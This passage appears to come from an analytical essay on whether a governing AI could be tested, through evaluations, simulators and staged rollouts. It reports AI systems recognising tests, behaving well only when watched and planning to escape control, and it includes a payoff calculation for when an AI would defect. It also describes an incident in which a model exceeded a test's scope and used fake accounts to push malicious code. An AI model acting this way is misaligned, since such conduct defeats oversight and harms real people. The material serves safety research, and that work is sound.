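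The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the mismatch between test results and real performance the evaluation gap. Much of the gap arises because real work involves unfamiliar complexity that tests leave out, so tests often overstate how useful a system is in practice. Models also contribute to the gap when they recognize tests or exploit loopholes in them. The report says both behaviors have become more common since January 2025, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. It adds that the risk isn't necessarily low when a red team (testers who play the part of attackers) finds no problem. Companies and governments still base decisions about releasing models partly on such tests.

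### A feature that tests almost never contain

Srivastava proved a limit on testing that applies both when a policy meets unfamiliar inputs and when it recognizes a test. Suppose that some feature is present in at most a fraction ε of test inputs and at least a fraction δ of real ones. (This ε is unrelated to the sensitivity in performative prediction.) The feature could be snow or the absence of any sign of a test. One candidate policy is safe, and another behaves identically to it when the feature is absent but harmfully when it is present. The tester draws $m$ inputs at random from the test distribution, sees only the policy's outputs, and has to estimate its average loss in deployment.

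Losses lie between 0 and 1, and $L$ is the difference between the harmful policy's average loss with the feature and without it. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error for at least one of the two policies is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

The factor $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ is the chance that none of the test inputs contains the feature. When none does, the two policies produce the same test results, although their average losses in deployment differ by at least $\delta L$. An estimate based on those results therefore cannot be close to both losses.

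For example, let the feature appear in one test input per million but in half of all real decisions, and let the harmful policy have a loss of 1 when the feature is present and 0 otherwise. Its average loss in deployment is then 0.5, while the safe policy's is 0. The chance that 10,000 tests include the feature at all is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01$$

or about 1%. The bound on the error is 0.5 × 0.99 / 4, or about 0.12. Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the policy was the harmful one should still think the chance is 9.9% after 10,000 clean results. A million tests would include the feature with probability 63%, and it takes about three million to raise that to 95%.

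Srivastava constructed these policies to be as hard to test as possible, and notes that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. A real policy that was dangerous in one setting might also behave a little oddly in others, which testers could notice.

The bound also assumes that testers draw their inputs at random. If they instead choose each input based on earlier answers, the bound is much weaker, only about 0.00000025 in the example. To defeat such testers, Srivastava scatters the feature so unpredictably that no strategy finds it faster than chance, but the feature is then as rare in real use as in tests and does little harm. To make the feature common in use but still impossible for testers to find, Srivastava has to assume that the deployment environment holds a cryptographic secret that the testers lack. How far the result applies to a governing policy therefore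 depends on whether real authority has features that testers cannot reproduce.

Testers could also look inside the model for signs that the feature is affecting its behaviour. Srivastava shows that even an imperfect internal detector could get around the bound, but the method needs samples of inputs from deployment, which nobody has before the policy starts governing.

### A safe test or a realistic one

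Independent researchers found the discrepancy in Volkswagen's cars by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for a governing AI would be to give it real power and watch. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that this leaves no safe way to test some systems. These are long-term planning agents, which are designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal better over a long time. If such an agent's goal is to maximise a reward that people can withhold, it has a strong incentive to remove those people's control.

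To find out whether an agent would escape human control, testers would have to give it a real opportunity, and it might succeed. They could give it a fake opportunity instead, but an agent that recognises the fake has a good reason to behave well, since passing the test is how it gets deployed. Michael Cohen said in an interview with the Center for AI Policy that such tests could work for years, and in hundreds of papers, on agents that did not recognise them. Those results would not be evidence of how the first agent to recognise a test would behave when given a real opportunity.

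A simple calculation shows how convincing the staging would have to be. Suppose an AI values taking control now at 100. If it tries during a test, the testers shut it down, which it values at 0. If it behaves well, it expects to take control after deployment, which it values at 90 because of the delay. When the AI thinks an opportunity is real with probability $q$, trying now has an expected value of $100q$, so it will try only if $q$ is above 0.9. If it thought a staged opportunity was 80% likely to be real, it would behave well and pass the test.

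The same calculation suggests a defence. An AI that is never 90% sure that a task is real will also behave well in deployment, so testers could mix staged tasks with real ones to keep it unsure. This might work for an AI with one job among many. It is much less promising for a governing AI, which would see the effects of its decisions all over the world for years. By the time it was sure, people might no longer be able to remove it.

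*Regulating advanced artificial agents* concludes that, because testing is unlikely to uncover these tendencies in sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, developers should not be allowed to build them and governments should tightly control the resources needed to do so. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that some such agents could in theory be magnificent, but that nobody knows how to make one that could escape human control but wouldn't. Cohen thinks the rule should be relaxed once there is a better theory of how to build them safely.

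Cohen has also proposed an agent that would avoid the problem. It works with one person in a sealed room and cares only about the reward it gets before the door opens, so it would have no reason to pass a test for the sake of later power. Cohen accepts that the sealed room would make the agent inconvenient for some uses, since it could not interact quickly with the economy. A governing policy would have to interact with the economy quickly and care about results decades away.

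One weakness of the argument is that it derives behaviour from incentives, so it applies only to AIs that plan towards a long-term goal. Cohen thought that the language models of the time were only weak examples of these, and that their strength came mostly from imitating human text. A governing AI might also have been trained to have no tendency to try to escape control. But the argument requires only that a dangerous governing AI, if there were one, could give the same results as a safe one in any test that was safe to run.

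An accident in July 2026 showed on a small scale how a realistic test can do harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, which was then its standard practice but no longer is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The model did this with only an internet connection, far less than any government has.

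### How often current models suspect a test

Current models very often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

That figure does not mean that the model could tell tests from real use 96% of the time. The model can consider the possibility of a test without believing it, and if it is equally suspicious during real work, its suspicion does not help it tell the two apart. To measure recognition, researchers also need to know how often the model suspects a test when there isn't one.

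Suppose a harmful policy did recognise 96% of tests, behaved well in all of those and misbehaved in the other 4%. In Srivastava's terms, ε would be 0.04, and 75 independent tests would still have a 95% chance of exposing the policy. The one-in-a-million example requires a policy that almost never fails to recognise a test.

This calculation is too optimistic if the tests that go unrecognised mostly involve everyday tasks. A request to tidy a spreadsheet is easy to make realistic, but it gives a harmful policy little to gain. An offer of control over a country's electricity grid would reveal much more but be much harder to make believable. So ε may be moderate for everyday tasks and close to zero for the tests that matter most for a governing policy.

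Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues among other things that there is little expected harm from unknown misalignment (behaviour or goals that the developers did not intend) that appears only in some contexts. The report lists as a limitation of its safety argument the possibility that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is more common than Anthropic believes. The *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had already given evaluation awareness as one reason why Anthropic's conclusions might be overconfident. In another review the following March, METR (2026) recommended investigating it in more depth.

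METR reviewed the August report too. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the conclusions did not change before publication.

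When a weak model passes its tests, we needn't worry much about whether it fooled its testers, because it could do only limited damage anyway. That reassurance does not apply to a governing AI, which would need to be extremely capable to do its job.

If testing before deployment is unreliable, people might rely more on monitoring afterward. But AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than expected.

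### Does suspicion change behaviour?

A model could recognise every test and still behave as it would in deployment. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this evaluation invariance. A fully invariant policy would pass premise 4, because its test results would carry over to deployment however strongly it suspected a test. Anthropic asks for something like this in its document on how Claude should behave. Claude may point out that a situation looks like a test, but it should act as if the consequences may be real.

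Some evidence suggests that Claude does not always manage this. According to cheema, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examine transcripts of automated audits, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 on 36%, and Opus 5 on 32%.

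These scores suggest that suspicion often has some effect, but it can affect a choice without making it better or worse. The model might only have explained the same decision more cautiously. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much Mythos 5.2's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, or in which direction.

The investigations of the July accident produced contrary evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and it gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. If the model attacks either way, its stated belief that nobody is real may be an excuse for the attack rather than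 its cause. Models from other companies gave similar results.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that the situation is simulated. This seems right, and it means that failed tests are more informative than passed ones. A model that attacks people it claims to think are simulated has shown that it is willing to act on poor reasons. If a model behaves well while it suspects a test, it may be well behaved in general or only careful when watched.

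Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the same kind of test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI, the two organisations involved in the accident, disagree about whether the reason was improved training or awareness of being evaluated. Both had studied the accident in detail, and Anthropic had built the model.

Comparing transcripts will not show whether suspecting a test changes how a model behaves. If a model misbehaves in 2% of the tests it suspects and 6% of those it doesn't, suspicion might be making it behave better, or the tests that look suspicious might happen to offer less temptation. To find out which, researchers would have to give the model the same task many times, change only how likely it thinks it is being tested, and compare the results. If the rate of misbehaviour stayed the same, that would be good evidence that suspicion doesn't affect the model's behaviour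 on that kind of task.

Such an experiment is feasible for a model that writes software or answers customers, since a staged task can be nearly identical to a real one. For a governing policy, researchers would need the AI to believe that it really governed the world, and an AI capable of governing would be hard to convince of that while somebody else was still in charge. They could show that when the AI manages a warehouse or a city's buses, its behaviour doesn't depend on whether it suspects a test, but they would have to assume that the same is true when it has power over everyone who might object.

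## What a simulated world can show

Researchers could let an AI govern a simulated world before anyone would trust it with the real one. They could simulate a century under its rule, then run the same century without it and compare the results, which is impossible with real history. They could also let a policy fail completely and start over. However, the AI might recognise the simulation as a test and behave differently than it would with real authority. Even if it behaved the same way, the results would describe the real world only as far as the simulator was accurate.

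### How small errors add up

In the reservoir example, a simulator would replace the rainfall. A simulator is a program that takes a situation and an action and produces the next situation and a score, using probabilities that its designers have assumed or estimated. The policy tested in it can be the same one that people intend to deploy.

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how far a policy's value in the simulator can be from its value in the real world. Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a policy's value lies between 0 and 100. Suppose also that the simulator scores every situation correctly and only its probabilities are slightly wrong. Let the per-step error η be the largest possible difference between the simulator's probability for an event at the next step and the true probability. If the true probability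 that the reservoir fills after a year of saving is 0.9 and the simulator uses 0.89, the error for that event is 0.01.

To derive the bound, imagine running the policy in both worlds from the same starting point. Because the probabilities differ by at most η, we can pair the two runs so that they move to the same next situation with a probability of at least $1-\eta$. The chance that they are still together after $t$ steps is then at least $(1-\eta)^t$. While they are together, the policy sees the same things, takes the same actions and gets the same scores. Once they separate, the worst that can happen is that one run scores 1 at every step and the other scores 0. The expected difference in score at step $t$ is therefore at most $1-(1-\eta)^t$, and the discounted differences add up to

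$$|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)| \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[1-(1-\eta)^t\big] \;=\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\eta)}$$

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves this version and shows that no smaller bound holds in every case. The older version of the lemma uses $t\eta$ in place of $1-(1-\eta)^t$, which gives a bound of $\gamma\eta/(1-\gamma)^2$. The two expressions are nearly equal when $t$ is small, but $t\eta$ eventually exceeds 1, the maximum for a probability.

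| Per-step error | Older bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

If a policy scores 95 out of 100 in a simulator with a per-step error of 0.001, its real value is at least 86. With an error of 0.01, the real value could be as low as 45. The older bound would allow a difference of 99 points between the score and the real value, so it rules out almost nothing.

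These figures are for an effective horizon of about 100 steps. For a century of daily decisions, with a discount factor of about 0.99997, a per-step error of 0.001 means the value can be wrong by as much as 97% of the whole scale. To keep the possible error below a tenth of the scale, η must be no more than about 3.3 in a million. If the simulator left out some kind of disaster, people would need about 900,000 days (almost 2,500 years) without one to be 95% confident that its daily chance was below that limit.

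In the worst case the bound describes, society in the simulator stays in good order and scores 1 at every step, while in the real world it has a 1% chance at each step of collapsing permanently and scoring 0 from then on. The simulator gives a value of 100 when the true value is about 50. Lobel and Parr used a pair of worlds like this to prove that their bound is tight.

A simulator's errors accumulate when the events it misses have lasting effects, and do less damage if the world can recover. If a collapsed society had a 10% chance of recovering at each step, the true value would be about 92, and the simulator would be wrong by only 8. A simulator of ordinary traffic can be useful despite many small errors, because a traffic jam it missed on Monday will probably have cleared by Tuesday.

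Where the errors are also matters. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) writes the difference in value as a discounted sum of one-step errors in the situations that the policy reaches in the real world. Even large errors about situations the policy never reaches therefore don't affect the result. But a simulator learned from records is most accurate in the situations that earlier policies reached. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma in which the error has one part for the simulator's mistakes on its data and another for the distance between the tested policy and the one that collected the data. Poor coverage therefore remains a problem when analysts build a simulator instead of reweighting the records.

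Simulator errors do more harm when designers use the simulator to choose a policy. Lobel and Parr note that the policy that does best in the simulator can fall short of the truly best one by up to twice the bound. Random errors can also make the chosen policy look better than it is. Suppose that designers try 100 policies, each worth 50, and that the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5. The highest-scoring policy will score about 62.5 on average, which is 12.5 points more than it is worth. An AI trained for millions of rounds in a simulator has in effect searched through far more than 100 policies, so its score may be high partly because it has found the simulator's mistakes.

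### Why pilots trust flight simulators

Airlines can teach an experienced pilot to fly a new type of aircraft entirely in a simulator, so the pilot's first flight in the real aircraft carries passengers. People accept this because regulators compare the simulator's behaviour with measurements from test flights, and because airlines make tens of millions of flights a year that could reveal a mistake. The physics of flight also doesn't depend on who is flying or what they learned in training.

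Even flight simulators are less reliable in conditions that are rare in real flight. In November 2001 an American Airlines Airbus crashed in New York, killing 265 people, after the co-pilot's repeated rudder movements tore off the tail fin. Investigators named parts of the airline's training programme as a contributing factor. They criticised a simulator exercise that could have led pilots to overestimate the turbulence behind other aircraft and taught them responses that would work quite differently in flight.

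A simulator of a governed world would need to predict people as well as physical things, and people react to the policy and to one another. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described an imaginary crowd of 100 people. One will riot whatever the others do, another will riot once one person is rioting, a third once two people are, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the second person waits for two rioters instead of one, only the first person riots. A survey would find almost no difference between the two crowds, yet a simulator that got that one person's threshold wrong would be wrong about what 99 of the 100 people do.

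Designers therefore have to decide how their simulated people will behave. They can assume that people pursue their own interests sensibly, they can copy the choices of real people, or they can use a language model to play each person. Researchers have tried all three and have sometimes checked the results against how real people behave.

### Simulated taxpayers

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) used the first approach to design taxes. Four simulated workers with different skills gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. A simulated government sets the tax rates at the start of each of ten periods and shares the revenue equally among the workers. The workers learn how to react to taxes by trial and error instead of following programmed rules. They try to earn as much as they can for as little effort as possible, while the government learns which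 rates give the best result. Zheng and colleagues scored each economy by multiplying a measure of income equality by total income.

The learned tax policy scored 16% higher than the next best, which used a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. That formula sets tax rates based on the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. Compared with no taxes, the learned policy raised equality by 47% and lowered total income by 11%.

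The workers in Zheng and colleagues' simulation also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. For example, suppose the tax is 40% on the first 100 coins earned in a period and 20% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 80 in tax, but one who earns 200 in the first and nothing in the second pays only 60. The learned tax policy still did well despite this avoidance. An advantage of simulation is that it can reveal reactions that the designers of a public policy had not listed in advance.

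Zheng and colleagues then tested the taxes on people in the United States, who played five-minute games in groups of four for real money. Each game used the learned taxes, the Saez formula, the US federal rates or no taxes. On the original score, the learned taxes did better than no taxes but only about as well as the Saez formula, so the 16% advantage did not carry over. On a second score, which gave more weight to the welfare of poorer players, the learned taxes did significantly better than all three alternatives.

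This was a fairly encouraging result for a policy that had never been tested on people, but the trial differed from the simulation in several ways. Zheng and colleagues turned off trading because they could not make a usable screen for it. They divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three because people earned less than the simulated workers. They used one fixed set of rates that had done well in simulation instead of letting the learned policy change the rates every period. They also left out 14 of the 125 games because total income was very low, which they took as a sign of connection problems or players who were not taking part. Low income can have those causes, but it can also be a failure of the tax policy, which a trial should be able to detect.

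People also blocked one another from reaching wood and stone, and sometimes trapped other players in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. Zheng and colleagues thought people did this partly because they could not trade. Simulated workers who wanted only to earn money had little reason to spend time on it.

A later version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) reported a 12% gain over the Saez formula on the original score in one four-worker economy. It also showed that in a much simpler economy, where the formula is known to be optimal, the method arrives at nearly the same taxes. Zheng and colleagues wrote that the method does not suffer from the Lucas critique, because the workers adapt to each new tax. That is true of the simulated workers, but for real people it depends on whether they want the same things and learn in the same way. Zheng and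 colleagues considered only rational behaviour, and they warned against applying their conclusions to any real economy.

### Simulated players copied from people

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether it matters how a simulator represents people. In a game used in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), four players each receive coins every round and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a referee divides it among the players. One player always receives ten coins, and the other three may receive as few as two each. Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate people who had played the game, then trained an AI referee to win the imitations' votes.

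In their best-designed experiment, they trained a second referee in the same way, except that its simulated players tried to maximise their own earnings instead of imitating people. Then 736 new participants played under both referees, in varying order, and voted for the one they wanted in a final round played for more money. The referee trained on imitations of people won 57.2% of the votes.

When players started with unequal amounts, the other referee had learned to pay mainly the three poorer players. Real people in the richer position soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, including the poorer players. When all four players started with the same amount, the referees did not differ reliably. An unrealistic model of people can therefore be good enough in one situation and misleading in another, and it took an experiment with people to tell these situations apart.

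A later game provides better evidence that a simulator can predict a policy's effects. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), an allocator hands out resources from a common pool, and players choose how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40%, but if they keep too much, the pool runs out. The researchers again trained simulated players on several hundred human games, all of which used simple rules, such as dividing the pool equally or giving most to whoever had returned most. They then trained an AI allocator on the simulated players and tested it on new people.

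The experiment had 160 groups of four, with 40 under each of three simple rules and 40 under the AI. The AI's groups earned about 150% more than groups under the best of the simple rules, and shared the earnings more equally. For all four allocators, the distributions of earnings, inequality and the other outcomes predicted using simulated players closely matched those of the real groups.

This is a counterexample to the broad claim that nobody can predict how people will respond to a policy without trying it on them. The AI's way of allocating resources was new, and the simulated players had learned only from games with other allocators. But the game itself stayed the same. The players still had one decision to make, the resources still grew at the same rate, and the AI could not change the rules or decide who could play. The researchers could also collect hundreds of complete games to learn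 from, while no comparable data exists for worlds governed by an AI.

The experiment is less informative about long horizons. The simulated players predicted that games under the AI would last 271 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 251, but the human games ended after 40 rounds, too early to test that prediction. Koster and colleagues had already written in the 2022 paper that their results did not imply support for "AI government", and that elected people should remain in charge of implementing public policies.

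### Societies made of language models

Imitations trained on one game cannot do anything outside it, but a language model can play a shopkeeper, a minister or a striking railway worker without further training. Researchers have used language models to simulate social networks, epidemics and wars. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed how researchers had checked the simulations in 35 such studies.

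Fifteen of the 35 studies relied entirely on subjective judgements, such as whether the simulated behaviour seemed believable, and 22 used such judgements as their main check. In some cases the judge was another language model. About half of the studies included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress over older social simulations. But the comparison often had little to do with the simulation's purpose. For example, researchers who want to know how a change to a social network's recommendations would affect its users need to show that the simulated users share and respond to posts as real ones do. Showing that they write like real users does not help much.

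The training data of language models also includes much of the social science that researchers use to check them. If simulated people show a well-known effect, the model may just be reproducing a published result. The size of the effect can also be wrong. One of the reviewed studies reproduced the herd effect, in which an early like or dislike on a post leads others to follow, but it was stronger among the simulated users than among people. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) cautions that simulated people may be too much alike. In Granovetter's crowd, everyone riots because each person is waiting for a different number of others to join, and nobody would start if a language model gave everyone the average level of caution.

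Most of the studies rested on a single run, although the same simulation can turn out differently each time. Cost is one reason. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a run with 100 simulated people cost about $5 with a cheap model in June 2025. Testing ten values for each of two assumptions, with ten runs per combination, would take 1,000 runs and cost $5,000, or $100,000 with a better model at $100 a run. Prices may fall, and a government could easily afford such sums. Larooij and Törnberg also describe a problem that would be much harder to solve, which is that language models can behave erratically in situations unlike those in their training data. A world under an AI government would be such a situation.

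One remedy is to compare simulations with what happened. For *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) collected 1,233 laws, regulations and other documents on AI governance, along with public records of who had lobbied, sued, invested or complied. They then asked language models to predict whether a measure would be adopted, whom it would affect, and whether it would help or harm them.

For adoption, each model's score was the average of the share of adopted measures and the share of failed measures it predicted correctly, so guessing would score 0.5. A model given only the measure scored 0.80. A simple rule based only on which country or state was considering the measure scored 0.86. Adding information about earlier political events raised the model's score to 0.89, slightly better than the simple rule.

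Le and colleagues also tested whether simulating a society of separate actors improves predictions. A single model that considered everybody at once scored 0.77 on predicting who would be helped or harmed, where 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.65 when a separate simulated agent represented each company, agency or group, and rose to 0.70 when the agents exchanged three rounds of messages. Although less accurate, simulating every actor separately produced a more detailed story about how the outcome came about.

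The details of the simulated story could depend heavily on the instructions. In one study of 13 simulated actors, none of the 77 coalitions included members from both the United States and China. When the researchers told the agents to reach across that divide, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. Le and colleagues accept that the instruction caused this difference. In another case, simulated versions of Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed a partnership to provide computing power for research. In reality, both companies contributed through a government programme to which six firms made separate commitments.

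After training on Le and colleagues' records of past cases, a small language model's score for predicting whom a law would help or harm rose from 0.60 to 0.72. Historical evidence can therefore improve a simulator as well as test it, at least for laws that resemble earlier ones. But the benchmark does not score the later changes that the simulator predicts, so a model could score perfectly and still be wrong about a law's effect on the economy in twenty years.

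It is also hard to make sure that a model's training data did not include the outcome it is asked to predict. The safest test uses measures decided after the model's training ended. But a bill counts as failed only when its legislature adjourns, which can take two years, and Le and colleagues found only three failed measures recent enough to use. They have kept 68 predictions to check after the current US Congress ends in January 2027.

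### Who checks the simulator

Even if a simulation correctly predicted what happened under past laws, we would still not know what would have happened without them. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, argue that prediction accuracy, the usual test, therefore cannot validate a policy simulation. DeepMind's games are a partial exception, because the researchers could give different policies to different groups and compare their average results.

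Luo and colleagues propose three conditions for using large social simulations in public policy. First, governments should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results, partly because the historical records used to check them may themselves be products of discrimination. Second, the people being simulated should help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure, and have a formal way to contest the results. Third, a public record should show who made each important choice, and whoever commissioned the simulation should not control its validation.

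The last condition would be difficult to meet when testing a governing AI. An AI capable of running the world would probably also be the best available builder of world simulators, so its developers would be tempted to let it build or improve the one used to test it. An error that favoured the AI might then be very hard for anyone else to find. Independent examiners could use a simpler simulator that they understood, but it would leave out more of the world.

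Accurate simulators can also be misused. Luo and colleagues point out that a simulation of a crowd at a large event could help organisers plan an evacuation or help an attacker cause the most harm. A simulator accurate enough to test how billions of people would respond to a governing policy would also be very useful for manipulating them.

### Other AIs in the simulation

In a governed world, AIs working for companies, states and individuals would react to the governing AI's decisions, as people would. Some of these AIs would look for ways around the decisions, much as the simulated taxpayers learned to lower their tax bills.

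AIs are easier to simulate than people in one way, because researchers can put an exact copy of an AI into the simulator if its owner agrees. But the copy might suspect that it was in a simulation and act differently, and the owner might replace the original with a new version within months. A test of a policy meant to last for decades would need AIs that nobody has built yet. The policy would also influence what those AIs were like, for example by funding some kinds of research and forbidding others.

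The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on the growth of knowledge and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. A simulator that could produce the AI research of 2050 in detail would already have done that research. Designers can partly avoid this problem by simulating a range of possibilities, such as rival AIs that improve slowly, quickly or not at all. They do not need to know how a future AI would work if they can estimate the limits of what it could do. But those limits are assumptions, and the history of AI gives little reason to trust forecasts of what AI will be unable to do.

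### Proofs about a model of the world

Some researchers hope for stronger evidence than a large number of simulated runs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a precise definition of safety, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets that definition in the modelled world. A proof covers every case the model allows, including rare ones that millions of runs might miss. It would also cover an AI that could recognise tests, as long as the proof was about the AI's actual program or about strict limits on its actions.

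A proof of this kind inherits the errors of its model. Suppose that somebody proves that a governing policy has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster within a century, and that the model's error for each day is at most one in 100,000. By the reasoning behind the simulation lemma, the model and the real world could separate at some point in the century with a probability of up to

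$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{36{,}525} \approx 0.31$$

Everything proved about the model could stop applying at that point, so the real-world guarantee is only that the risk is below about 31%. Improving this figure would require a better model rather than a more rigorous proof.

Andrew Dickson (2024) made a similar objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Mathematical proofs are about symbols, so applying one to the physical world requires an accurate model and detailed measurements of the starting conditions. Dickson argued that nobody has either for many of the dangers people worry about.

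Dalrymple and colleagues knew that any model would be imperfect, so they wanted it to represent uncertainty, including uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. A proof can then cover a set of possible worlds. For the reservoir, a proof that saving is better could cover every world where the chance of a full reservoir after a release is below 0.525. The proof would be useful as long as the real world was one of them.

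For a governing policy, a small set of worlds might leave out the real one. A large set would be more likely to include it, but would probably also include worlds where the policy leads to disaster, and then no proof that the policy is safe in every world can exist. The method is more promising for a narrow system whose effects engineers can model well, such as the controller of a single dam. A failed attempt to prove a governing policy safe can still be useful, because it may show exactly which assumption about the world the policy's safety depends on.

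### What a simulator can rule out

An inaccurate simulator can still expose a bad policy. Examiners could make the simulated world easy, with honest statistics, obedient officials, predictable weather and no hostile AIs. If a policy still let a city run out of food, the examiners would have good reason to reject it, since the real world would present the same problem along with many others.

Sometimes a policy fails in a simulation because the simulation lacks something that would have helped the policy in reality. For example, a policy that relies on people's sense of fairness could fail among simulated players who care only about money. Examiners should therefore find out why a policy failed before they reject it. Still, rejecting a good policy by mistake usually does much less harm than putting a disastrous one in charge of the world.

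This kind of screening can be useful but insufficient. Suppose that 90 out of 100 proposed policies are bad, and that simulation rejects 60 of the bad ones and one of the ten good ones. Of the 39 that remain, nine are good. The share of good policies has risen from 10% to 23%, but anyone who deployed one of the remaining policies at random would still choose a bad one about three times out of four. The benefit also shrinks if developers keep adjusting a rejected policy until it passes, because the changes may only make it better at passing the simulation.

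Simulations can also show which assumptions matter most. The society that has a 1% chance of collapse at each step is worth about 50 if it can never recover. Halving the chance of collapse raises its value to about 67. Giving the society a 1% chance of recovery at each step instead has almost exactly the same effect. If examiners found this pattern in many different simulators, they would have a reason to spend less effort estimating the exact chance that a governing AI would fail, and more effort studying whether people could recover if it did.

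Researchers can only vary the assumptions they have thought to include. When Zheng and colleagues let people play in their simulation, they learned that real players would trap one another in corners. They could have changed the tax rates and the workers' skills many times without discovering this.

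## What a staged rollout can show

People might test a governing policy through a staged rollout in the real world, which contains everything that a simulator leaves out. The AI gains scale or authority in steps, and people review the results after each one. If citizens respond in ways that nobody predicted, as the players who trapped one another in corners did, people find out while the AI governs only one city.

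### Regions, fields and degrees of authority

Suppose the AI first governs one small region, then ten, then all 200 in the world. The first region would show whether the AI can do the ordinary work of government, such as paying pensions on time and keeping hospitals staffed. It would also show how the policy's measures interact when all are in force. Neighbouring regions without the AI would provide a comparison. But a small region has no army or foreign policy of its own, and outsiders can rescue it if something goes wrong. Residents who dislike the policy can also leave, which gives the AI a reason to treat them well that it would lose once it governed everywhere.

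A rollout by field would give the AI control of one field at a time across the whole world, perhaps water first, then energy, then taxation. Engineers would learn how the AI handles a problem at full scale, including rivers that cross borders, but they would learn how its water policy works alongside its tax policy only once it controlled both. The order also matters, because an AI that runs only water and energy still faces courts and police that somebody else controls, and handing those over would change the conditions in which it runs everything else.

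The AI could instead gain authority gradually. It might begin by giving advice, then act only with approval, then act unless someone vetoes the decision, and finally act with nobody able to overrule it. The approval stage produces a record of what the AI proposed and what people rejected. Suppose officials reject 5% of its proposals in the first year and 0.1% in the fifth. The AI may have improved, or the officials may have stopped reading. An examiner could check whether they are still reading by secretly adding 50 deliberately harmful proposals. If the officials catch 45, the low rejection rate is evidence that the AI has improved, but if they catch only three, they are no longer a check on it.

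AI companies already release some models in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June it launched a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards. A staged release can reveal a lot about what a model can do and how people might misuse it. But this one did not test how the model would govern, because the model had no authority over anyone and the organisations could stop using it at any time.

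### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a rollout goes perfectly. To work out what this proves, let a trial be one region governed for one year, let a failure be a disaster such as a famine, and let $p$ be the unknown chance of failure in each trial. If the trials are independent, so that the result of one tells us nothing about the chances in another, the probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

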